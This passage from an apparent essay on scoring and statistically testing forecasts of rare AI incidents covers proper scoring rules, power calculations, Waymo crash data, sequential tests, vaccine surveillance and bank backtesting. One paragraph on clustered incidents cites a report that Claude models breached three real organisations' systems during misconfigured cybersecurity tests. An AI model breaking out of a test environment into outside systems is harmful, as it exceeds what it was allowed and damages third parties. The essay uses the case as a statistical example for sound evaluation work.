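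Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. In their simulation, a well-informed forecaster knew the mean of the distribution that produced each outcome, and a second forecaster knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes. A third, the "extremist", also knew each mean but always added 2.5 to it, about three times the typical forecast error. These are their average log scores.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
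|---|---|---|
| Well-informed | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Long-run distribution only | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist forecaster was by far the worst overall but the best on the largest outcomes. This effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict, as serious AI incidents surely are. In the invented year, a forecaster who always gave a 100% chance of a report would have a perfect record if the evaluator scored only quarters with a report.

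More generally, Lerch and colleagues explain that a proper score becomes improper when the evaluator multiplies it by a weight that depends on the outcome. Leaving out quiet periods gives them a weight of zero. Dividing by a baseline's actual score, as in the skill calculation above, also makes the weight depend on the outcome.

An evaluator can safely group cases by what the forecaster said, for example by taking every window given at least a 50% chance of an incident and checking how many had one. For counts, the evaluator can emphasize bad outcomes by keeping only the later terms of the ranked probability score. Starting at x = 8 tests how well a forecaster judged the chances of nine or more reports, ten or more, and so on. The score still includes every window, however many reports it had. In the simulation, weighted scores of this kind ranked the well-informed forecaster first again.

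### Totals and averages in a fixed-count window

A fixed-count window always ends with an incident, but it doesn't favor forecasters who exaggerate the risk as long as the evaluator scores all the time up to the k-th incident. Those forecasters then lose points in every week without an incident. The window favors them only if the evaluator scores just the weeks with incidents, or discards windows that reach their deadline before the k-th incident.

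However, the evaluator has to add up the scores rather than average them over each window. Suppose forecasters state the chance of a report each week, the true chance is always 20%, and the window closes at the first report. The window lasts five weeks on average. If someone says p every week, four quiet weeks and one with a report give an expected total Brier score of

4p² + (1 − p)²

This is lowest at p = 20%, the true chance. If the evaluator instead divides each window's total by its length in weeks, τ, the average score for a window is p² + (1 − 2p)/τ. Its expected value is lowest when p equals the average of 1/τ, which is 40% because windows that end in the first week or two raise it. Forecasters would therefore do best by reporting twice the true chance.

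The log score has the same problem. Over an exposure T that ends at the k-th incident, a forecaster with a constant rate ρ gets a total score of ρT − k ln ρ, apart from terms that are the same for every forecaster. The expected total is lowest at the true rate. Dividing by T moves the minimum to the average of k/T, which is higher than the true rate, so forecasters can improve their expected score by overstating the rate.

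In each week, a forecaster who states the true probability, given everything that has happened so far, has an expected score at least as good as anyone else's. The same is true of the expected total over all scored weeks, because the evaluator decides whether to score another week before knowing what will happen in it.

The argument requires that the decision to close a window depend only on what has already happened, and that forecasters submit each forecast before its week begins. Every week must count, including the last. The window's expected length must be finite, and the weekly score differences must be bounded. A deadline and a minimum probability ensure both. Late reports make the first condition harder to meet because they can move a window's close to an earlier date.

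Total log scores also have the advantage, noted by Lerch and colleagues, that the difference between two forecasters' totals is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio: the probability one forecaster gave the whole record divided by the probability the other gave it. Suppose five reports arrive in 12.5 billion sessions. The total for a forecast rate of 0.4 per billion is 0.97 better than the total for a rate of 0.2, so the record was 2.6 times as probable under the higher rate. This ratio, like a gamma-Poisson forecast, doesn't depend on the stopping rule.

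To publish an average, an evaluator can add up the score differences from all the windows, then divide by the total number of weeks. With many windows, the result will have the same sign as the expected total. If forecasters instead state a single distribution at the start of each window for the time of the k-th report, each window produces one score, and the evaluator can average these scores over a number of windows chosen in advance.

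## How many incidents it takes to tell two forecasts apart

Five reports in 12.5 billion sessions were only 2.6 times as probable under a rate of 0.4 per billion sessions as under a rate of 0.2. Chance could easily produce evidence that weak, so before an evaluation window starts, an evaluator should work out whether it is likely to contain enough reports to tell the forecasts apart.

With Poisson forecasts, the expected number of reports determines this. If the true mean is a and a forecaster states b, the forecaster's expected log score is worse than the best possible one by

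a ln(a/b) − a + b

Suppose one forecaster expects μ reports and another expects 2μ. The correct forecaster's expected lead is 0.39μ if the higher forecast is right and 0.31μ if the lower one is. For a given μ, the lead doesn't depend on the length of the window, so a year with two expected reports distinguishes the forecasters no better than a week with two. Splitting the window into more questions doesn't help either. If the evaluator divides the second half of the invented year into 184 daily counts, and one forecaster's mean is always double the other's, the daily leads add up to exactly the lead for the whole half-year.

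### An empty record

If the expected number of reports is μ, the chance of no reports is e^(−μ), which falls to 5% when μ is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. At the usual 5% level, an empty record is therefore grounds to reject only forecasts of more than about three reports. A forecast of two can't be rejected, because it implies a 14% chance of no reports. The threshold is higher for true incidents, since some go unreported. If only 40% are reported, three expected reports correspond to 7.5 expected incidents, so an empty record is grounds to reject only forecasts of more than about 7.5 incidents.

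*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this bound to self-driving cars. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. That rate averages three deaths in about 275 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. They concluded that developers couldn't prove safety by test-driving alone before the public used the cars.

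A single death raises the bound from 3.0 expected deaths to 4.7, and the distance needed to support the claimed rate from 275 million miles to about 435 million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) studies the effect of a death using a method that also includes prior confidence that the car meets an engineering goal. As the claimed rate approaches that goal, the total distance needed grows without limit, but the extra distance needed after a death stays bounded.

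Fleets have since grown far beyond RAND's hypothetical 100 cars. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about 50 million of them since the end of March. In three of its five cities, it recorded no crashes with a serious injury or death. Multiplying Waymo's mileage in each city by the human crash rate there gives the number of such crashes expected from human drivers.

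| City | Miles, millions | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0.004% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 15% |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence of a lower rate, but an average human driver would match the Atlanta record about one time in seven. The Austin record is borderline. It passes the one-sided test used here, which requires 3 expected crashes, but a two-sided 95% interval would require about 3.7.

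### How many reports a test needs

Once there are reports to count, the evaluator can calculate how many are needed to detect an error of a given size. The calculation is easier with the square root of the count than with the count itself. For a count X with mean μ,

√X ≈ √μ + (X − μ)/(2√μ)

The standard deviation of X is √μ, so the standard deviation of √X is about 1/2 whatever the mean is.

Suppose the evaluator tests a forecast of μ₀ and accepts a 5% chance of rejecting it when it is right. The threshold for √X then lies 1.645 standard deviations from √μ₀. For 80% power, the square root of the true mean has to lie another 0.842 standard deviations beyond the threshold. The two square roots must therefore differ by (1.645 + 0.842)/2, or 1.243. If the true mean is R times the forecast, this gives

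μ₀ = (1.243 / (√R − 1))²

The last column of the table comes from exact Poisson probabilities instead of the approximation.

| Error to detect | Expected reports if the forecast is right | Expected reports if it is wrong | Exact requirement if the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate is double | 9 | 18 | 9.1 |
| True rate is half | 18 | 9 | 19.4 |
| True rate is 50% higher | 31 | 46 | 30.1 |
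| True rate is 20% higher | 170 | 204 | about 169 |

When a forecaster's error is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of reports needed to detect it. A window with enough reports to detect an error of a factor of two will therefore usually have too few to detect an error of 20%.

The approximation is good except when the rate halves. With 18 expected reports, rejecting the forecast at ten or fewer gives a 3% false-alarm rate, and rejecting at eleven or fewer gives 5.5%, which is too high. The evaluator therefore has to use ten as the cutoff, which gives a power of only 71%.

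These figures assume that the forecaster has stated a mean. Showing that the rate changed between two windows takes more data, because chance affects both counts. The difference between the square roots of the two counts has a standard deviation of about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for a single count, which doubles the number of expected reports needed. For two windows with equal exposure, detecting a doubling takes about 18 expected reports in the earlier window and 36 in the later one. An exact test with 54 reports in total has about 77% power, so 20 and 40 would be a safer target.

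A long second window can't make up for a first one with few reports. In the invented example, two reports are expected in the first half-year, and the reported rate then doubles. Suppose the evaluator watched the agents for so long afterwards that they knew the new reported rate exactly. If the rate had always been that high, four reports would have been expected in the first half-year, and only a count of zero would be low enough to reject that possibility. The true chance of zero was 14%, so the evaluator would have had a 14% chance of confirming the doubling.

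### Power in the invented example

In the second half of the invented year, one forecaster expects 4.5 reports and another expects 9. The evaluator can reject the lower forecast if nine or more reports arrive. The chance of that is 4% if 4.5 is right and 54% if 9 is right, so the test would miss the lower forecaster's error 46% of the time if 9 is right.

The higher forecast is even harder to test. The evaluator could reject it at the 5% level only if there were three or fewer reports, which would happen just 34% of the time even if the lower forecast of 4.5 were right. With four to eight reports, the evaluator could reject neither forecast. One would still score better, but the evaluator shouldn't treat that lead as established.

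To reach 80% power against the lower forecast, the evaluator needs 45 billion sessions, enough to expect about nine reports at that forecast's rate of 0.2 per billion. Counting from the start of the third quarter, that takes 3.1 quarters if use keeps growing by half each quarter, or five if use stays at the third quarter's level. The table shows the power at the end of each quarter if use keeps growing.

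| Quarters observed | Exposure | Lower forecast | Higher forecast | Reports needed to reject the lower | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5 | 29% |
| 2 | 22.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 9 | 54% |
| 3 | 42.75 | 8.55 | 17.1 | 15 | 73% |

Closing the window slightly before the end of the third quarter would give the test more power. At 42.3 billion sessions, 14 reports are enough to reject the lower forecast, and the power is 79%. A little more exposure raises the threshold to 15 reports, which lowers the power. With counts this small, an evaluator who can choose the amount of exposure should calculate the power at several nearby closing points and choose one before the window opens.

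### Which crash severities Waymo's mileage can settle

Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take more than 11 billion miles of driving to show, with 95% confidence and 80% power, that an autonomous fleet's death rate is 20% lower than human drivers'. Their formula slightly underestimates the distance because it uses the improved fleet's smaller variance for both kinds of error. An exact 5% test over 11 billion miles has about 75% power. At Waymo's recent pace of 50 million miles a quarter, driving that far would take more than 50 years.

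Comparing injury rates takes far fewer miles because injuries are more common. Kalra and Paddock's figure for reported injuries is 161 million miles, which Waymo has already passed. The next table gives the number of crashes implied by Waymo's published rates and reductions, and the smallest reduction that a one-sided 5% test would have an 80% chance of detecting. The table treats the human rates as exact.

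| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Smallest reduction detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 8% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 12% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | about 30% |
| Death | about 6 | Not published separately | about 86% |

The figure for deaths uses a rate from Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on surface streets in four areas where Waymo operates. At that rate, a fleet with Waymo's mileage would have about six vehicles in fatal crashes, and the evaluator could reject the human rate only if the fleet had one or none. RAND's older rate, which counts deaths instead of vehicles and covers all US roads, would give only three deaths, so even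 a record of no deaths would barely be enough to reject it.

Waymo has driven more than enough miles to judge its effect on injuries and airbag deployments, and enough to detect a large drop in serious injuries. Its mileage is still too low to show a reduction in deaths unless that reduction is enormous. Waymo gives insufficient mileage as its reason for not reporting fatal crashes as a separate category.

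Teoh and colleagues' comparison covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Every row below covers the same mileage, but the intervals are much wider where the counts are lower.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Head-on | 3 | 0.45 | 0.14 to 1.38 |
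| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |

With n crashes, the interval runs from roughly the estimate divided by e^(1.96/√n) to the estimate multiplied by the same factor. That factor is 1.3 for 64 crashes and 7.1 for one. The 900,509 human crashes add almost nothing to the uncertainty. This study is consistent with both a forecast that Waymo would have more cyclist crashes than human drivers and a forecast that it would have half as many. Waymo's more recent figures, which cover five times the distance but only crashes with injuries, show nine cyclist crashes against 65 expected.

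### Forecasts of 1% and 2%

Yes/no questions about rare incidents have the same problem, although a large number of questions can hide it. Suppose one forecaster always says 1%, another always says 2%, and the truth is 1%. When no incident happens, the 2% forecast has a Brier score 0.0003 worse than the other. When one does, its score is 0.0197 better. The correct forecaster therefore leads by 0.0001 per question on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.002. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of independent questions is

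(2.487 × 0.00199 / 0.0001)² ≈ 2,450

Only about 24 or 25 of those questions will resolve yes, and nearly all the evidence about which forecast is better comes from that count. There were also too few events for the 10,000 earthquake bins to give a clear ranking in many cases, or for three yearly totals to validate the hackathon model's intervals.

An evaluator who only wants to know whether 2% is too high needs about 970 questions. With that many, a 2% forecast implies 19.4 incidents, the exact requirement for detecting a halving. Comparing scores to find out which forecast is closer to the truth takes more questions. The Brier scores are equal on average when the true probability is 1.5%, so the evaluator has to distinguish 1% from 1.5% instead of from 2%.

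The comparison still takes thousands of questions with the log score. It takes about 3,110 when the true probability is 1% and about 3,910 when it is 2%, compared with about 4,850 for the Brier score at 2%.

Few evaluators will have thousands of independent questions about AI incidents. Asking about 100 developers in each of 25 months would give 2,500 questions, but they wouldn't be independent if many of the developers used the same models or software.

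### Incidents that come in clusters

When incidents are dependent, each one provides less information. If the variance of the count is three times its mean, the standard deviation of its square root grows by a factor of √3, and the required number of reports triples. Detecting a doubling then takes about 27 expected reports instead of 9, and a halving about 54 instead of 18. In the invented example, the evaluator would need 135 billion sessions, which would take about 5.2 quarters with growth, or 15 quarters at the third quarter's level.

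An evaluator who ignores clustering will also reject good forecasts too often. Suppose reports always arrive in threes and a forecaster correctly expects nine. A Poisson test rejects the forecast at 15 or more reports, which would happen about 4% of the time if reports were independent. But 15 reports are only five clusters, and five or more clusters occur 18% of the time when three are expected. Seeing no reports is also weaker evidence against a forecast. The chance of no clusters is 5% when three are expected, so an evaluator who sees no reports can reject only forecasts of more than nine.

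Tests of AI agents are likely to produce clusters of incidents. In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anadolu Agency reported that three models had entered the systems of real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. If one outside testing partner had set up all the evaluations, a single mistake could explain all three breaches. It could also explain breaches by the models of any other developer that hired the same partner. The three breaches may therefore provide little more evidence than one would about how often agents break out of tests in general.

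Collecting more incidents in the same window doesn't always compensate for dependence among them. Suppose a popular model or a wave of press attention raises or lowers the rate for the entire window by a typical 30%. With nine expected reports, the variance is 9 + (0.3 × 9)², or 16.3, which is 1.8 times the mean. With 100 expected reports, the variance is 1,000, or ten times the mean. The relative error never falls below 30%, however many reports arrive, so the evaluator needs more windows in which that influence can differ.

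An evaluator can use the past record to help choose a variance, but a short record isn't reliable. Even if reports are Poisson, the ratio of variance to mean across ten equal windows will usually fall between about 0.3 and 2.1. A ratio near 1 over ten quiet quarters therefore doesn't rule out substantial clustering.

### Pooling similar incidents

When one kind of incident is too rare for the evaluator to tell two forecasts apart, they can combine it with other kinds. This always requires an assumption about what the combined cases have in common.

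Pooling counts across categories hides errors that cancel out. Suppose eight privacy incidents and two physical ones occur. One forecaster expected eight and two, and another expected two and eight. Both forecast the correct total of ten, but if the evaluator adds the log scores for each category, the first forecaster leads by 8.3. Adding scores doesn't require the categories to have the same rate, but it does give more influence to categories with more incidents. The evaluator also has to allow for any cause that affects several categories at once.

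A pooled figure can mislead when applied to a new setting. For example, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes combines a 96% reduction at intersections with a 48% reduction in front-to-rear collisions. In a city where front-to-rear collisions made up a larger share of crashes, the overall reduction could be much smaller even if the cars drove equally well.

An evaluator who pools incidents across developers assumes that their systems are equally risky per unit of use, unless each developer is given a separate rate. For driverless cars, the data needed to check this assumption are mostly missing. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that companies other than Waymo don't publish their driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, but they couldn't calculate a crash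 rate without the mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by pooling every company's reports and comparing only the mix of crash types, though it acknowledges that this method gives no information about rates.

Insurers often use credibility weighting, which combines a company's own record with the industry average and gives the record more weight as the company's exposure grows. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) demonstrates its pricing method with Waymo's mileage as the exposure. The gamma-Poisson method is a simple version. Suppose a developer has two reports in 10 billion sessions, the industry average is 0.4 per billion, and the evaluator gives that average the weight of 30 billion sessions. The developer's own rate of 0.2 per billion then gets a quarter of the weight, and the combined estimate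 is 0.35 per billion. The 30 billion figure is an assumption about how much developers differ, and it should be smaller if they differ a lot.

Counting less severe incidents gives the most data, but it assumes a fixed share of them become severe. That share can be very different for a new technology. At human rates, about 5.7% of the injury crashes in Waymo's comparison would be serious, which predicts about ten serious crashes among Waymo's 183, but Waymo reports three. Part of the gap may be temporary, because Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown until it obtains the report.

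Empty vehicles can also change the share of crashes that cause injuries. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars had nobody inside. Of those 31, 25 were in crashes that only damaged property, compared with 18 of the 33 occupied cars. A forecaster who used the ratio of injuries to crashes for human drivers would therefore expect too many injuries. With AI agents, the share of incidents that cause serious harm could instead be higher than with older software, since the same mistake can do much more damage when an agent has more permissions.

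Evaluators often pool data across time as well. Waymo combines all its software releases because splitting the miles by release would reduce statistical power. This is reasonable for judging the service's overall record, but it could hide a worse recent release. Someone forecasting the next quarter needs to decide how relevant the miles driven on older releases are.

### Errors that more incidents don't reduce

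Collecting more reports makes the estimate of the reported rate more precise, but not the estimate of the reporting probability r. Suppose the evaluator's estimate of r has a typical relative error of 30%. With n reports, the relative error of the estimated underlying rate is about √(1/n + 0.3²). This error is 45% with nine reports, 32% with 100 and 30% with 10,000.

In the invented example, waiting another year would therefore make it more certain that the reported rate had doubled, but it would not show how much of the increase came from the disclosure rule.

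The human benchmark for injury crashes also depends on the share of crashes reported to the police, which is uncertain. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate accordingly. With this correction, the reduction is 82%, and with 183 crashes, the 95% interval from chance alone is roughly 79% to 85%. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74%, well below that interval. Waymo says that a confidence interval for the correction is hard to calculate because the correction comes from several sources, and that underreporting may differ between places.

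Teoh and colleagues read each crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 25 driverless Waymo crashes as clear cases and 39 as "maybe", and included both to be conservative. Using only the clear cases would lower Waymo's relative rate from 0.32 to about 0.12. The published interval of 0.25 to 0.40 accounts for chance but not for the choice of which crashes to include. Data from more miles would narrow the interval around either figure but wouldn't show which figure is right.

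Better records could narrow the gap between them. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies describe damage in standard categories and that regulators require mileage by month and location. In June 2025, US regulators also raised the damage threshold for reporting crashes, bringing it closer to the threshold for human drivers. This change should leave fewer doubtful cases in future counts.

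## Testing forecasts while incidents are still being reported

After a run of incidents, people want to know whether a forecast has failed before the evaluation window closes. An evaluator can test the forecast while reports are still arriving, but not with an ordinary significance test, which is valid only if the data are tested once.

### Why repeated looks raise the false-alarm rate

In the second half of the invented year, the ordinary test rejects the lower forecast of 4.5 if there are nine or more reports, with a 4% chance of a false alarm. If the evaluator also tests the forecast at the end of September, when five reports are enough to reject it, the chance of a false alarm on at least one of the two dates is 6.3%. An evaluator who runs a 5% test after every new report will wrongly reject the forecast in 18% of such half-years, and is certain to do so eventually if the testing never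 ends.

A fixed-count window also stops at an incident, but it avoids this problem because the evaluator chose the count beforehand. If that count is five, only the arrival time of the fifth report can lead to a rejection. An evaluator who stops at a striking run of incidents would have stopped just as readily at the third or seventh report if it had come surprisingly early.

Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally good forecasters predicting 600 yes/no outcomes and compared their Brier scores with a t-test at the 5% level. When they also ran the test after 150, 300 and 450 outcomes, it found one forecaster better 12% of the time, and 15% in their worst case. They suspect that stopping based on interim results is common. It can also happen with old data, when researchers try a method on a small part of the record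 and continue only if the results look promising.

### A running likelihood ratio

To compare two Poisson forecasts continuously, the evaluator can keep a running total of the log likelihood ratio. If the higher forecast has a rate of ρ₁ and an expected count to date of μ₁, and the lower one has ρ₀ and μ₀, then after n reports the total is

n × ln(ρ₁/ρ₀) − (μ₁ − μ₀)

Each report adds to the log likelihood ratio the logarithm of the ratio of the two rates on the date of that report. Elapsed exposure subtracts the difference between the two expected counts. In the invented example, the higher rate is always double the lower one, so each report doubles the likelihood ratio. Each billion sessions without a report lowers it by 18%.

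| Date | Reports so far | Lower forecast | Higher forecast | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | 4 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 31 December | 9 | 4.5 | 9 | 5.7 |

The nine reports were 5.7 times as probable under the higher forecast as under the lower one. The ratio has to reach 20 for the evaluator to reject the lower forecast with at most a 5% chance of error, regardless of when the evaluator stops.

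The reason for 20 is easiest to see as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the lower forecast, so that the gambler's money always equals the likelihood ratio. If the lower forecast is right, the bets are fair, and the average amount of money stays at $1 however long the game lasts:

Σ [e^(−μ₀) μ₀^n / n!] × 2^n × e^(−μ₀) = e^(−μ₀) × e^(2μ₀) × e^(−μ₀) = 1

Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching $20 and has a chance p of getting there. The average final amount is then at least 20p. Since that average can't exceed $1, p is at most 1/20. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds no matter when or how often the evaluator checks.

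If the higher forecast is right, the log ratio rises on average by ln 2 − 0.5, or 0.19, per expected report. Reaching a ratio of 20, whose logarithm is 3.0, therefore takes about 16 expected reports, or about 39 billion sessions. The agents would reach that total in the first quarter of the following year if use kept growing. If the lower forecast is right, rejecting the higher one takes longer, about 49 billion sessions.

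On 31 December, the ratio needs 11 reports to reach 20, whereas the ordinary test needs nine. If the higher forecast is right, the ratio reaches 20 at some point in the half-year 35% of the time, while the ordinary test has 54% power. However, the evaluator can stop the ratio test early or continue it into the next year without invalidating it.

*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes the original version of this test, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which also has a lower threshold. For a 5% error rate and 80% power, Wald's approximate thresholds for the likelihood ratio are 16, where the evaluator rejects the lower forecast, and 0.21, where the evaluator accepts it. This version suits an evaluator who must eventually choose one of the two forecasts.

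The guarantee also depends on the Poisson assumption. If reports always came in threes, each cluster would multiply the ratio by eight. The ratio would then reach 20 in about 14% of half-years when the lower forecast was right, compared with under 2% if reports were independent. Counting each cluster once, as in a fixed-count window, avoids this error.

### Betting on scores

The likelihood ratio tests whether a stated rate is right, but an evaluator may only want to know which of two forecasters scores better, even if both are wrong. Henzi and Ziegel designed bets for this comparison as well. The bets produce e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 when the hypothesis being tested is true. If each bet is placed after the previous result is known, the evaluator multiplies the e-values together and rejects the hypothesis once the product reaches 20.

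For example, let the hypothesis be that the earlier forecaster who always says 1% has a better Brier score than the one who always says 2%. Their expected scores are equal when the true probability is 1.5%, so the evaluator bets that it is higher. If the bet assumes 2%, each incident multiplies the money by 2/1.5, or 1.33, and each question without an incident multiplies it by 0.98/0.985, or 0.995. If the true probability is 2%, the expected log of the money reaches the threshold after about 3,900 questions, including about 78 incidents. Betting only that the true probability is not 1% would take about 770 questions and 15 incidents.

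The method makes no assumption about how incidents arise. Forecasters must commit to each forecast before the outcome, and the evaluator must choose each bet using only past information. The method still works when incidents cluster within a month, provided the question is whether the month will have any incident. It also allows dependence between months, because the hypothesis concerns the expected score given everything known at the time.

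The method is less powerful because it makes so few assumptions. Henzi and Ziegel compared forecasts of rain at four European airports, using about five years of results for each. Ordinary tests and e-values mostly led to the same conclusions. But for forecasts five days ahead at Brussels, the ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.0002, while the e-value was 17, below the threshold of 20.

Their hypothesis is also demanding, since it requires one forecaster to be at least as good as the other at every point in time. Rejecting it shows only that the other was better at some point. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, test the average difference instead. They calculate a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has a 95% chance of containing the true average difference at every date so far. This test seems better suited to AI incidents, because one forecaster may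 do well until a disclosure rule takes effect and badly afterwards.

Choe and Ramdas's main method requires scores with a fixed upper limit. The Brier score has one, but the log score has one only if forecasts are kept above a minimum probability. They used the method to compare forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. It favoured the odds only from about the 10,000th game. Comparing forecasts of AI incidents may take fewer questions, because two such forecasts can easily differ by a factor of ten, while baseball forecasts differ little. Even so, nobody will have 10,000 incident questions.

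An evaluator who fixes the number of forecasts in advance can also use the method in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011), which allows forecasts to depend on earlier outcomes and the true probability to differ for every question. Given the past, the gap between an outcome and its true probability averages zero. The errors in the score difference therefore tend to cancel even when the questions aren't independent or alike, and with many questions their average is approximately normally distributed.

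The margin of error is difficult to calculate because it depends on p(1 − p) for each unknown true probability p. Using the largest possible value, 1/4, is safe but makes the interval five times too wide for events with a 1% chance. Lai and colleagues instead group questions with similar probabilities and estimate the variance within each group.

Similar methods can test calibration. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, use e-values to test whether outcomes are spread evenly across the forecast distributions. The evaluator may stop the test at any time.

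### Vaccine safety monitoring

Vaccine researchers have long had to test for rare harms while data are still arriving. In the United States, the Vaccine Safety Datalink combines records from several health plans and checks them weekly. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls that Datalink researchers first used Wald's test, which requires choosing a specific increase in risk to test for. They found that the same vaccine could appear safe or dangerous depending on whether they chose a 20% increase or a doubling.

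A slightly raised risk can count as evidence of safety when the alternative hypothesis is too extreme. If 10 events are expected and 12 occur, the record is 1.2 times as probable under a 20% increase as under no increase, but more than five times as probable under no increase as under a doubling.

Martin Kulldorff and colleagues solved this with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which they published in 2011. It compares the expected rate with whichever higher rate best fits the data so far. For c events when μ are expected, with c above μ, the log ratio is

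μ − c + c × ln(c/μ)

In the invented example, nine reports against a forecast of 4.5 again give a log-likelihood ratio of 1.74, because the best-fitting rate is exactly double the forecast. But choosing the alternative after seeing the data makes a high ratio easier to reach, so the threshold has to be higher. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give a critical value of 3.30 for monitoring that ends at five expected events, which corresponds to a ratio of 27 instead of 20. With 4.5 expected, the test would again need 11 reports to reach the threshold.

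A single event can trigger this test if it occurs when only about 0.014 events were expected. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring at least three events before signaling usually gives more power and often a faster signal, because the threshold can then be lower. The first two columns of power figures below come from their calculations for a true doubling of risk. The last column is for an ordinary test at the end.

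| Expected events at the end of monitoring | MaxSPRT, one event can signal | MaxSPRT, at least three events | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 51% | 54% |
| 10 | 69% | 73% | 84% |
| 20 | 92% | 94% | 97% |

MaxSPRT has less power than the ordinary test, but it can give a warning much sooner. When monitoring can run to 20 expected events and the risk has doubled, a signal comes on average after about seven expected events.

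MaxSPRT suits AI incidents well in one respect. It limits monitoring by the number of expected events instead of by date, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how fast use will grow. But the evaluator has to fix that limit and the threshold in advance, and OHDSI (2024), a network for research on health data, calls MaxSPRT inconvenient for this reason. In a contest between forecasters, though, fixing them in advance seems more of a safeguard than a burden.

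Vaccine researchers also have much better records of exposure, because they know who received a dose and when. Even so, they have difficulty detecting increases in rare outcomes. *Implementing near real-time vaccine safety surveillance using the Clinical Practice Research Datalink* (2017) tested a system based on British medical records. The system had more than 80% power to detect an increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after influenza vaccination only if the risk had at least quadrupled. For the more common outcome of seizures after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, a 2.5-fold increase was enough.

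A change in reporting can also distort this kind of monitoring. When Davis's group tested the method on historical data, an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its safer replacement, probably because the health plans had become better at recording seizures at about the time of the switch. The researchers got the correct result only after adjusting for the trend. A sequential test controls the errors caused by checking the data repeatedly, but it assumes that the expected count is correct.

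### Counting exceptions at banks

Banks forecast their trading losses with a figure called value at risk. With a 99% model, losses should exceed this figure on only 1% of days. Regulators count the days when they do over 250 trading days, and the average for an accurate model is 2.5. The Bank for International Settlements publishes three zones for this count, and a bank's zone affects its capital requirement.

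| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier | Chance if the model is accurate | Chance if exceptions are twice as common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89% | 44% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3% |

The chances in the table are calculated from the binomial distribution, which the BIS also uses. A bank whose model misses half the risk has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone, so small counts make this test unreliable, as they do any test of AI incidents. But the zones make the uncertainty explicit. According to *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, the version of the rules from the Saudi central bank (SAMA), an amber-zone result could come from an accurate or an inaccurate model, and the bank can present more information before the regulator acts.

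An evaluator could use similarly strict zones for AI forecasts. With 4.5 reports expected, the amber zone would begin at eight reports and the next zone at 14. If nine reports arrived, the forecast would fall in the amber zone, and the evaluator would examine exposure and reporting before judging the forecaster.

Counting exceptions ignores when they happen. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk* (Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2003) cites a study of six large US banks. The banks had fewer exceptions than expected, but the exceptions were large and seemed to cluster in time and across banks. Earlier studies, including Kupiec (1995), had mostly used artificial portfolios.

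Christoffersen and Pelletier test the gaps between exceptions instead. If a 99% model is right, the gaps average 100 days, and the chance of an exception tomorrow doesn't depend on how long ago the last one was. They fit a Weibull distribution to the gaps, and its shape parameter b equals 1 when the chance is constant in this way. If b is below 1, there are too many very short and very long gaps. They treat an unfinished gap at either end of the record as censored. In simulations reported in the published version (Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2004), the new tests had considerably better power than existing ones in realistic cases.

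This method transfers to AI incidents if the evaluator measures the gap between incidents by the number of reports expected in that time rather than in days, since growth in use would otherwise shorten the gaps. A low b would suggest that incidents cluster and that the Poisson guarantee no longer holds. But AI incidents, unlike a bank's daily losses, are not known almost immediately, and someone has to decide whether an event counts as one incident or several.

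### Late and withdrawn reports

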